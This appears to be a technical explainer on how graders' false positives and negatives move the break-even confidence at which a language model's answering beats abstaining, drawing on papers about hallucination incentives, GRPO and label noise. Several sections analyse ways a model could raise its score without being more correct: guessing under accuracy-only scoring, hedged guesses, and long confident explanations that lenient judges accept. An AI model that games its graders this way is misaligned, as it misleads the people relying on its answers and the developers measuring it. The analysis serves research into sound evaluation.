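# How grader errors shift the incentive to answer or abstain

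## Graders, scoring rules and the choice to answer or abstain

A language model can answer a factual question or decline, for instance by replying "I don't know". Developers train and test models on far more questions than people could mark by hand, so they use software, called a grader, to decide whether each answer is correct. A scoring rule then turns the grader's decision into points. In a test, the points add up to the model's score, while in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring replies more likely, they shape how the model behaves. In both cases, the points set a threshold for how likely an answer must be to be correct before answering earns more points on average than declining. A grader that passes wrong answers or fails right ones changes this threshold, usually without anyone intending it.

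### Three outcomes

Researchers usually sort replies into three classes, as in SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the classes with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, so a reply that gives his name is right. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, because even a hedged contradiction of the reference answer counts as wrong. "I don't know" and advice to look the match up online are both classed as "not attempted", which the research literature usually calls abstention.

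### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders compare a reply with an answer key. The strictest of these, exact match, passes only a reply that has the same string of characters as the key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, gives the standard example, in which a string match may fail "0.5" when the key is "1/2", even though the two are equal. More elaborate graders strip formatting or test whether two expressions have the same value. For computer code, the grader runs the program against a set of tests.

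Many developers now use a second language model as the grader, or judge. A reference-based judge receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. The protocol in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) requires the judge to decide whether the candidate is correct with respect to the reference it was given, so a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will still reproduce any mistake in the reference. A reference-free judge must rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. Developers use one when there are no reference answers, which *From Text to Voice* (2026) describes as common in commercial use. That study tested three models on turning requests into calls to software tools, and judges scored all three higher without the reference than with it. The judges may have missed errors when they had no reference, but *From Text to Voice* suggests that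 they became too strict about small deviations when they had one.

Developers train preference models on comparisons between replies to the same question. A preference model outputs a number for how good a reply looks, without classifying the reply as true or false. It has an error rate in the sense used below only after someone picks a score above which a reply counts as accepted.

Real systems mix these types. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), the grader for search questions tries exact match first, and a model judge checks an extracted answer only if the match fails. The judge can accept correct answers in unexpected wording, but it can't overturn an exact match. Compared with exact match alone, this method can therefore only add acceptances, which can include mistaken ones.

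### Counting a grader's errors

A grader can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, of which 600 are in fact right.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The false positive rate, α, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. The false negative rate, β, is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 60 out of 600, or 10%. The grader's discrimination, J = 1 − α − β, is the acceptance rate for right answers (90%) minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones (5%), which is 0.85 here. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

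*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that a reference-based judge made 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones in 624 answers, the strict ones mostly because the references were incomplete. These counts show that the judge erred mostly on the strict side, but calculating α and β also requires the numbers of right and wrong answers. A low α doesn't guarantee that most accepted answers are right. If the grader in the table marked 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones from a weaker model, it would accept 90 of the right and 45 of the wrong, so a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. The same problem can arise on questions where a model ought to abstain, because most of its guesses on them are wrong.

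"Right" in these definitions means factually correct, so errors in the answer key count as grader errors. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, reviewed the disagreements by hand, and estimated that about 3% of the questions had real faults. Typical faults were ambiguous wording and reputable sources that contradict each other.

How much a reference answer helps a judge depends on the task. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given background knowledge instead and 0.645 for a judge given neither. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It equals (1 + J)/2, so the best and worst of these figures correspond to a J of about 0.84 and 0.29. Part of the gap arises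 because the correct answers under review simply repeated the reference. On a different task, in which judges looked for errors in text written from an article, a judge with a reference but no article did no better than a judge with neither (0.552 against 0.565). A reference is useful when it gives the only acceptable answer, which is mostly the case for short factual questions but not for long explanations.

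### The payoff rule

For now, let the grader make no errors. A right answer earns R points, an abstention a, and a wrong answer W, with R larger than W. If the answer that the model would give has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

pR + (1 − p)W

and abstaining earns a. Answering is better when the first quantity exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p > t, where t = (a − W)/(R − W).

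The number t is the required confidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) connects this kind of comparison to a rule for answering or abstaining that Chow published in 1970.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Then t = (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, t = (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. The choice between these two rules can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o leads by about nine points per hundred questions under the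 first rule, but under the second it scores −22.6 and Claude scores −7.2.

A designer can also start from the confidence threshold t and work back to the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t). Substituting this into the formula gives back t, because R − W = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. Some papers start from the penalty instead and call it λ. For example, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove the same rule in *EchoSpec* in the form t = λ/(1 + λ).

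The formula uses only differences between payoffs, so adding a constant to all three or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid penalties that grow without limit as t approaches 1. It rescales the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which keeps the required confidence at t. For the same reason, giving half a point for "I don't know" has the same effect on the choice to answer as a one-point penalty for errors.

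Some scores set an implicit threshold for answering. SimpleQA also reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei and colleagues warn that it can reward guessing. One more attempt raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being correct exceeds half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% benefits on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being correct.

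This is useful in practice only if something in the model tracks p. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. But when the researchers asked the same question 100 times, the answers a model gave more often were also more often right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency roughly equalled the accuracy. So the models contain a signal that training could use, even where their stated percentages are unreliable.

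### How training turns grades into behaviour

Much of the training discussed in later sections uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a group of replies to each question, 64 in the original work, and the grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then updates the model to make replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, scored 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The average is −1/8, so the abstentions are slightly above it and become more likely. This is the result the payoff rule gives if p is the share of right answers among the model's attempts, since two out of five is less than the required 0.5. The model doesn't need to calculate anything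 for this to happen. When every reply in a group earns the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. Because the updates depend on the grader's scores and not on whether the replies are actually right, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note.

The original version also divides each centred score by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Yang and colleagues show that in a group with no right answers, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is a tenth of a point or nine points. The designer's choice of t therefore has no influence on these groups, most of which come from hard questions. Yang and colleagues leave out the division, as do Bottman and Oblomkov, which keeps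 the penalty's size in the update.

### The case against scoring by accuracy alone

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the payoff rule is central to hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models produce. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts got three different wrong dates. They argue that errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays arise in the earliest stage of training, when a model learns the statistics of a large body of text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training fails to remove these errors, in their account, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and nearly all benchmarks count only accuracy. Under that scoring, a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while "I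 don't know" never earns any.

In their proof, a grader is binary if it gives every reply 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. At least one reply earns a 1, so even if the test-taker doesn't know which, at least one has a positive chance of earning it. That reply has a higher expected score than any abstention, whatever the test-taker believes. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model judge rates replies on a ten-point scale whose wording could still place an honest "I don't know" below a helpful reply with factual errors.

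They propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored. Each question would state a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, much as some school exams state that wrong answers lose marks. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A version of the paper for *Nature* followed in 2026 under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, which names accuracy scoring as the cause. Georgia Tech's notice about the article has the same title.

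The proof establishes only which reply scores best, but there is also empirical evidence that training pushes a model to give that reply. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search an encyclopedia, with exact match as the only reward, and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on those questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

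The proposed remedy depends on the grader judging correctness accurately. The proof about binary grading does not, because if abstentions always earn 0, some reply still earns the 1 even under a careless grader, so guessing remains best. With a positive threshold t, answering beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being *correct* exceeds t, but this holds for every t only if the grader accepts all correct answers and no others. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders fall short of this. They mark four of their ten benchmarks as using language models to grade and concede that a wrong bluff may sometimes be graded as correct. In an appendix, they add that judges have accepted long incorrect answers even in mathematics, which can encourage hallucination. They do not calculate how far such errors move the threshold. A model earns points for answers that the grader accepts. Unless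 α (the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers) and β (the rate at which it rejects correct ones) are both zero, the chance of acceptance differs from the chance of being right at every level of confidence except p = α/(α + β).

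## How false positives and false negatives move the break-even confidence

Suppose for now that a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on its subject or wording. The grader can then accept an answer in two ways. Either the answer is right and the grader recognises it, which has probability p(1 − β), or the answer is wrong and the grader passes it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)α. Together these give the acceptance probability:

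q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + (1 − α − β)p = α + Jp.

As p rises from 0 to 1, q rises linearly from α to 1 − β. With a perfect grader, it rises from 0 to 1.

Points depend on the grader's verdict, so q takes the place of p in the payoff rule. The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of short factual questions, makes this easy to see. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the confidence that the question asks for. With perfect grading, the expected score for answering is p − τ. With an imperfect grader it is q − τ. Every scoring rule with three payoffs reduces to this form after shifting and rescaling, with τ equal to the required confidence t. Answering therefore beats abstaining when α + Jp > t, and if J is above 0 this means

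p > p*, where p* = (t − α)/J.

This p* is the break-even confidence. A lenient grader can cause too much answering when the penalty for wrong answers is mild and too much abstaining when it is severe. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, so that J = 0.75. If the designer wants answers only above t = 0.5, the break-even confidence is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.75 = 0.40, so some answers that are more likely wrong than right have a higher expected score than abstaining. If the designer wants answers only above t = 0.9, the break-even confidence is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.75 = 0.933, so abstaining has a higher expected score than some answers the designer wants.

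The same shift occurs in GRPO. The earlier group of eight replies had two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0. With correct grading, the average reward was −1/8, so training made abstentions more likely. Under the lenient grader, the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for a right answer and 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 for a wrong one. The group's expected average is then (2 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.60)/8 = 0, the same as the reward for abstaining, so on average training no longer favours abstentions. Two of the five attempted answers were right, so p is 0.40, which is the break-even confidence under this grader.

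Gupta and Joshi give an equivalent formula for rewards without an abstention option, and note that α then drops out of GRPO. This happens because α raises the expected score of every answer by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes it, leaving a learning signal scaled by J. In groups that contain abstentions, α doesn't cancel, because it raises the expected score of answers but not of abstentions. False positives therefore favor answering, even when they are completely random.

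Methods that estimate a model's confidence from graded samples have the same problem. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, so t is 0.5. It estimates p as the share of a group's attempts that are correct, and makes abstaining more attractive when that share is below one half. But a model judge decides which attempts are correct, so the share estimates q rather than p. With the lenient grader above, a question with p = 0.40 has an expected share of 0.50, and the method makes no adjustment on average.

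### When every answer pays, or none does

If α exceeds t, then p* is negative. The grader accepts wrong answers so often that answering is always better than abstaining, even when the answer is certain to be wrong. If 1 − β is below t, then p* is above 1, and the best policy is to always abstain, because the grader rejects too many right answers for even a certain one to be worth giving.

Severe penalties make the second case easy to reach. At t = 0.9, a false negative rate above 10% is enough to produce it, however few wrong answers the grader accepts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives the payoffs for τ = 0.85, where a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Its grader normalises the text of each answer and compares it with a list of accepted forms. If such a grader rejected more than 15% of right answers, no answer would be worth giving at τ = 0.85.

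J also determines how strong the incentive is. The expected gain from answering is proportional to q − t, which equals J(p − p*). With J = 0.29, roughly the figure for the judge without a reference in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, each extra point of confidence above break-even adds less than a third as much expected gain as it would under a perfect grader. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and the best policy is to answer everything or nothing, depending on whether α exceeds t. If J is negative, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, so answering beats abstaining only when p is below p*.

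### Which way a grader pushes

Whether a grader favours answering or abstaining depends on its two error rates and on t. Subtracting t from p* gives

p* − t = ((α + β)t − α)/J,

which is negative when t is below α/(α + β) and positive when t is above it. In the first case the grader favours answering and in the second it favours abstaining. For the lenient grader the crossover is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, which lies between the two values of t used above.

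Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, so about 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The lenient grader rejects 45 of the right answers (5%) and accepts 20 of the wrong ones (20%). Its error rate is much higher on wrong answers, but there are so few of them that the model gets 25 fewer acceptances than it should. With a penalty of 9, the 875 accepted answers earn 875 points and the 125 rejected ones lose 1,125, for a total of −250. Correct grading would give 0. If each answer instead has a 50% chance of being right, the grader rejects 25 right answers and accepts 100 wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the total is +150, while correct grading would again give 0.

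An equivalent rule uses the penalty directly. If a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, the grader favours answering when α/β is greater than the penalty for a wrong answer. The lenient grader's ratio is 4, so it favours answering at a penalty of 1 and abstaining at a penalty of 9.

| α | β | Crossover | p* at t = 0.25 | p* at t = 0.5 | p* at t = 0.75 | p* at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
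| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | below 0 (always answer) | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.93 | above 1 (never answer) |

The second and fourth rows have their false positive and false negative rates swapped, so J and the total error are the same. At t = 0.5, the break-even confidence is 0.40 in one row and 0.60 in the other. A grader's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether its errors encourage answering or abstaining. When the two error rates are equal, the break-even confidence stays at 0.5 for t = 0.5 but rises for stricter thresholds.

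*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same crossover in benchmark scores. A judge with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 overestimates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 0.75 and underestimates it when the true value is above 0.75. The paper's formula applies to a whole test set, but the algebra is the same for a single question with probability p.

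A grader that makes only one kind of error always shifts the break-even confidence in the same direction. If it never rejects a right answer, the crossover is at 1, and the shift favours answering at every t below that. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the crossover is at 0, and p* = t/(1 − β) is above t for every positive t. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes a grader of this second type. On 141 answers, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. At these rates, a required confidence of 0.5 becomes a break-even confidence of 0.86, and at t = 0.8 abstaining has a higher expected score than even an answer that is certain to be right.

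The study used these labels to choose how to convert a model's stated confidence into a probability. At a threshold of 0.8, the conversions chosen with exact-match labels accepted 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 than the raw stated confidence, and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. This is the expected direction, because a conversion fitted to the grader's labels estimates q instead of p. The chosen conversion's disadvantage was smaller in a repeat on 255 new questions, and its interval included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

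The effect of a shift depends on how many questions fall between t and p*. A model whose answers are nearly all either very likely or very unlikely to be right will hardly change its decisions when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.4. The decisions that do change also lose few points. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, answering at p = 0.45 loses only 0.1 points on average by the true score. The losses are much larger in extreme cases. If false negatives push p* above 1 at t = 0.9, the model abstains even on answers that are 99% likely to be right, each of which would earn 0.90 points on average.

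### Earlier versions of the result

The payoff rule goes back to work on machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. In a 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977, edited by Ashok Agrawala), C. K. Chow states that the machine should accept a character when the probability of its most likely reading is at least 1 minus a rejection threshold. Chow cites a 1957 paper for the proof that this rule is optimal. The threshold is the loss from a rejection minus the loss from a correct reading, divided by the loss from an error minus the loss from a correct reading. With losses written as negative payoffs, the threshold becomes (R − a)/(R − W), which is 1 − t.

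Chow also showed that the error rate can't exceed the rejection threshold. So if a model knows its own p and answers only when p is above t = 0.5, at most half of its answers will be wrong. If it instead maximizes its expected score under the lenient grader, it answers when p is above 0.40, and up to 60% of its answers can be wrong.

Chow's rule does not account for grader errors. The method for handling them comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort examples into two classes, when some of the training examples have the wrong label. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies class-conditional noise, in which the chance that a label has flipped depends only on the true class. If "right answer" is the positive class and the grader's verdict is the noisy label, the flip rate is β for positives and α for negatives. The paper assumes that α + β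 < 1, which is equivalent to J > 0.

With clean labels, the best classifier predicts "positive" when the true probability of a positive exceeds 1/2. Natarajan and colleagues prove that noisy labels move this cut-off to (1/2 − α)/(1 − α − β) in the notation used here, which is p* at t = 0.5. They also show how to weight the two kinds of mistake so that the cut-off returns to 1/2. To correct for grader errors when abstention is allowed, the scoring rule can be built for a threshold of α + Jt instead of t, though this requires knowing α and β.

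Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, extend the result to any threshold and to a wider family of label errors. (Their α is the share of accepted answers that are wrong and their β is the share of rejected answers that are right, unlike the α and β used here.) They show that the probability that an answer is marked correct always rises with the probability that it is correct. Answering therefore still earns the highest expected score on the questions that a model is most likely to get right, and only the cut-off moves. They also note that equal flip rates leave a threshold of 1/2 unchanged, as in the third row of the table.

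Replacing p with q in Chow's comparison applies these papers' results to a case none of them covers, a language model that earns points for "I don't know". The direction rule follows from that replacement by algebra. The extensions below to misread abstentions, hedges and choice of style go beyond these papers but use the same comparison of expected payoffs.

### Scoring that gives nothing for abstaining

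Under the usual benchmark rule of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, t is 0 and p* = −α/J, which is never positive. Errors in grading answers can't make abstaining the better choice, because an answer can't score below 0 and an abstention scores 0. False negatives lower the average score of a right answer, and false positives raise that of a wrong one. Even if a grader rejects 90% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a guess with p = 0.3 has an expected score of 0.03. The proof by Kalai and colleagues also covers such graders, as long as every abstention earns 0.

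### Errors on the abstentions themselves

Graders also have to recognise abstentions, and some do this by judging the content of a reply. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of scoring rules stated in the prompt, two model graders disagreed on whether 2.5% of replies were abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids most of this ambiguity by requiring the exact string "IDK", although it counts an empty reply as an error.

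Suppose a grader pays a share γ of abstentions as if they were correct answers and a share δ as if they were wrong ones. An abstention then earns γR + δW + (1 − γ − δ)a on average. Putting this in place of a in the formula for t gives an effective threshold of

t′ = t + γ(1 − t) − δt,

and the break-even confidence becomes (t′ − α)/J. Abstentions paid as correct make abstaining more attractive, and abstentions paid as wrong make it less attractive.

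At t = 0.5, the lenient grader with α = 0.20 and β = 0.05 has a break-even confidence of 0.40. If it also grades 10% of abstentions as correct, t′ is 0.55 and the break-even confidence rises to 0.47. If it instead grades 20% of abstentions as wrong, t′ is 0.40 and the break-even confidence falls to 0.27. Errors on abstentions can offset or add to errors on answers, so a grader that is accurate on answers may still give a poor incentive.

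The two errors shift the threshold by different amounts when t is not 0.5. At t = 0.9, grading 5% of abstentions as correct raises the threshold by only 0.005, while grading 5% of them as wrong lowers it by 0.045. Each abstention graded as wrong receives the full penalty of 9 points, so abstaining earns −0.45 points on average instead of 0. A designer who sets a high penalty to encourage caution therefore needs a grader that almost never mistakes an abstention for a wrong answer.

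Under 1/0/0 scoring, δ makes no difference, because wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0. Of the errors covered so far, only γ can make abstaining the better choice under this rule. If a grader accepts 10% of abstentions as correct but only 2% of wrong answers, and rejects 10% of right answers, the break-even confidence is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.09. The model then scores higher on average by saying "I don't know" whenever its best guess has less than a 9% chance of being right.

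### Hedged guesses

A model can also give a hedged guess, such as "I'm not certain, but it may have been Wout Weghorst". A grader might give this reply full credit if the guess is right and count it as an abstention if the guess is wrong, so the model could gain from guessing without risking the penalty for a wrong answer.

To see when hedging raises the expected score, suppose the grader makes no errors on plain answers or plain abstentions. It marks a hedge with a right guess correct with probability c, and otherwise counts it as an abstention. It counts a hedge with a wrong guess as an abstention with probability f, and otherwise marks it wrong. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and let the guess be right with probability p. If p = 0.5, c = 0.8 and f = 0.6, a plain answer and an abstention both score 0 on average. A hedge averages 0.8 when the guess is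 right and −0.4 when it is wrong, for an overall average of +0.2.

Compared with a plain answer, hedging gains when the grader forgives a wrong guess and loses when it withholds credit for a right one. Compared with abstaining, it gains when a right guess earns credit and loses when a wrong guess goes unforgiven. Hedging beats both when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), lie between

(1 − f)/c × t/(1 − t) and f/(1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

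In the example, hedging is best for every p between 0.33 and 0.75. At t = 0.9, the range is 0.82 to 0.96. For any t strictly between 0 and 1, such a range exists exactly when c + f is more than 1. If the grader credits every right hedge and forgives every wrong one, the range covers every p strictly between 0 and 1. A model that maximizes its expected score will then hedge on everything it isn't certain about, so its replies will no longer separate what it probably knows from what it probably doesn't.

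Forgiveness has no value under 1/0/0 scoring, because an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer. SimpleQA's strict rule for hedged contradictions corresponds to f = 0, so under that rule hedging can never score higher than both answering plainly and abstaining.

Chow's comparison still works when a grader gives partial credit. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for a general loss, which is to reject when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. Partial credit can still discourage abstaining. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes a grader for measuring correctness that gives 0.25 to a reply listing several candidates and 0 to a reply with no substantive answer. If a developer used these scores as a training reward, listing candidates would score higher than abstaining on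 every question.

### Errors that depend on the question or the style

The assumption that errors depend only on correctness rarely holds exactly. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a more general form of the formula for q, where α and β can differ for every example. Each kind of question a grader marks therefore has its own break-even confidence, (t − α)/J, calculated from the error rates for that kind.

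Average error rates can hide this completely. Suppose that on history questions a grader accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, while on chemistry questions it accepts no wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones. If the two subjects have equal numbers of right answers and equal numbers of wrong ones, both average rates are 20%. At t = 0.5 these averages give a break-even confidence of 0.5, the same as with an error-free grader. But the break-even confidence is 0.17 for history and 0.83 for chemistry, so a model does best by answering many history questions it would probably get wrong and abstaining on many chemistry questions it would probably get right. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart can only respond to the average rates.

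Something like the chemistry case occurs with real judges. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer questions from memory or abstain. A right answer scored 1, abstaining 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so t was 0.5. At the strictest setting, four judges accepted only 13% to 45% of right answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, but 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. For former states, 1 − β was therefore below t with every judge, so even a model that was certain of the capital would score higher by abstaining, whereas for present-day states it would score higher by answering. The models trained on these verdicts learned to abstain on questions about many former-state capitals they knew.

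Using a different threshold for each category is an older idea. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class to correct for those errors, and tests this on remote-sensing images from several sensors. When a grader's errors vary by category, they also effectively create separate thresholds, though unintentionally.

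A model can lower its break-even confidence by answering in a style that the grader judges more leniently. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers when they are short (α = 0.05) and 40% when they come with a long, confident explanation (α = 0.40), and rejects 10% of correct answers in either style (β = 0.10). At t = 0.5, the break-even confidence is 0.53 for a short answer and 0.20 for a long one. Since the model can choose the style, it does better to answer than to abstain whenever its confidence is above 0.20. Long answers never have a lower expected score than short ones. If the grader accepted more than half of the wrong long answers, every question would be worth answering.

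A stricter threshold reduces this advantage. At t = 0.9 the break-even confidence is 1.00 for both styles, because the explanation helps only when the answer is wrong, and the model must almost always be right for answering to score better than abstaining. The long style would help at this threshold only if it also made the grader reject fewer right answers.

An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end of it. If only 5% of a model's wrong answers use the long style at first, an audit would give an average α of about 0.07. If training then leads the model to use the long style everywhere, α rises to 0.40, even though the grader hasn't changed.

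## Audits of how often graders accept wrong answers and reject right ones

The break-even confidence for a real grader depends on its false positive rate, α, and its false negative rate, β. Researchers estimate both by auditing a sample of answers that the grader has marked. They get labels for these answers that they trust more than the grader's, then count how many of the wrong answers the grader accepted and how many of the right ones it rejected.

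### Why agreement is not enough

Many papers report only how often the grader agrees with the trusted labels, which leaves out the direction of the errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, gives the full counts for one model judge. Two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers against the official ones. The judge agreed with the raters in 88.3% of cases, rejected an answer they considered right in 10.8%, and accepted one they considered wrong in 0.9%. Since 72% of the answers were right and 28% were wrong, β is 15% and α is about 3%. At a required confidence of t = 0.5, the break-even confidence p* is 0.57, which is above t, so this judge's errors favour abstaining. A judge with the two error counts swapped would also agree with the raters 88.3% of the time, but its p* would be 0.19.

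An audit of a strong model often gives an imprecise estimate of α, because it contains few wrong answers. Suppose 20 of 200 audited answers are wrong and the grader accepts 2 of them. The estimate of α is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Even if β is known to be 0, p* at t = 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.49. The estimate is also imprecise when an audit finds no false positives. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, but α could still be as high as about 11%.

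Sampling several answers to each question makes the intervals wider than sampling the same number of answers to separate questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 1,000 answers to 125 questions carry about as much information as 210 answers to separate questions.

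Studies of rule checkers usually report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Recall equals 1 − β, but precision does not equal 1 − α, because it also depends on how many of the graded answers are right. A checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.86 has an α of about 0.9% if half the answers are right, and about 3.5% if 80% are.

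In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge looks for errors, so a "false positive" is a right answer that it flags as wrong. The false positive rate of 0.044 for the judge with a reference is therefore β here. Combined with the balanced accuracy of 0.919, it gives an α of 0.118 and a p* of 0.46 at t = 0.5. Reading "false positive" as a wrong answer accepted would swap the two rates and give a p* of 0.54, above 0.5 instead of below it.

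### Where the trusted labels come from

Human labels depend on the raters' rules. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs raters to mark underspecified answers as wrong, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20". But the raters in *Beyond Case Law* accepted some underspecified answers that the judge had rejected. Under the stricter rule from *Judging the Judges*, those rejections would count as correct, so the judge's β would be lower even though its verdicts were the same.

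Raters should also give their labels before they see the grader's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. An audit that showed raters the verdict first would tend to underestimate both error rates.

Large audits often use a stronger model for most of the labels. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and compared 1,000 of its labels with human ones. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. The evidence is weaker in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), as the paper acknowledges. In one of its benchmarks, humans labelled 15 of 54 groups of test cases, and a model tuned until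 its scores were on average within 0.3 of human scores labelled the other 39. On those 39 groups, the audit mostly measures agreement between two models, so it misses any mistakes they share.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers without labels by rewriting the reference answer. Rejecting a mathematically identical rewrite is certain to be a false negative, and accepting one that changes the meaning is certain to be a false positive. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of a single software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. These rates describe constructed test cases, and a model may rarely write its answers in the forms that fail. But they show that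 a checker's name is not enough to identify its error rates.

### Bias in judged accuracy

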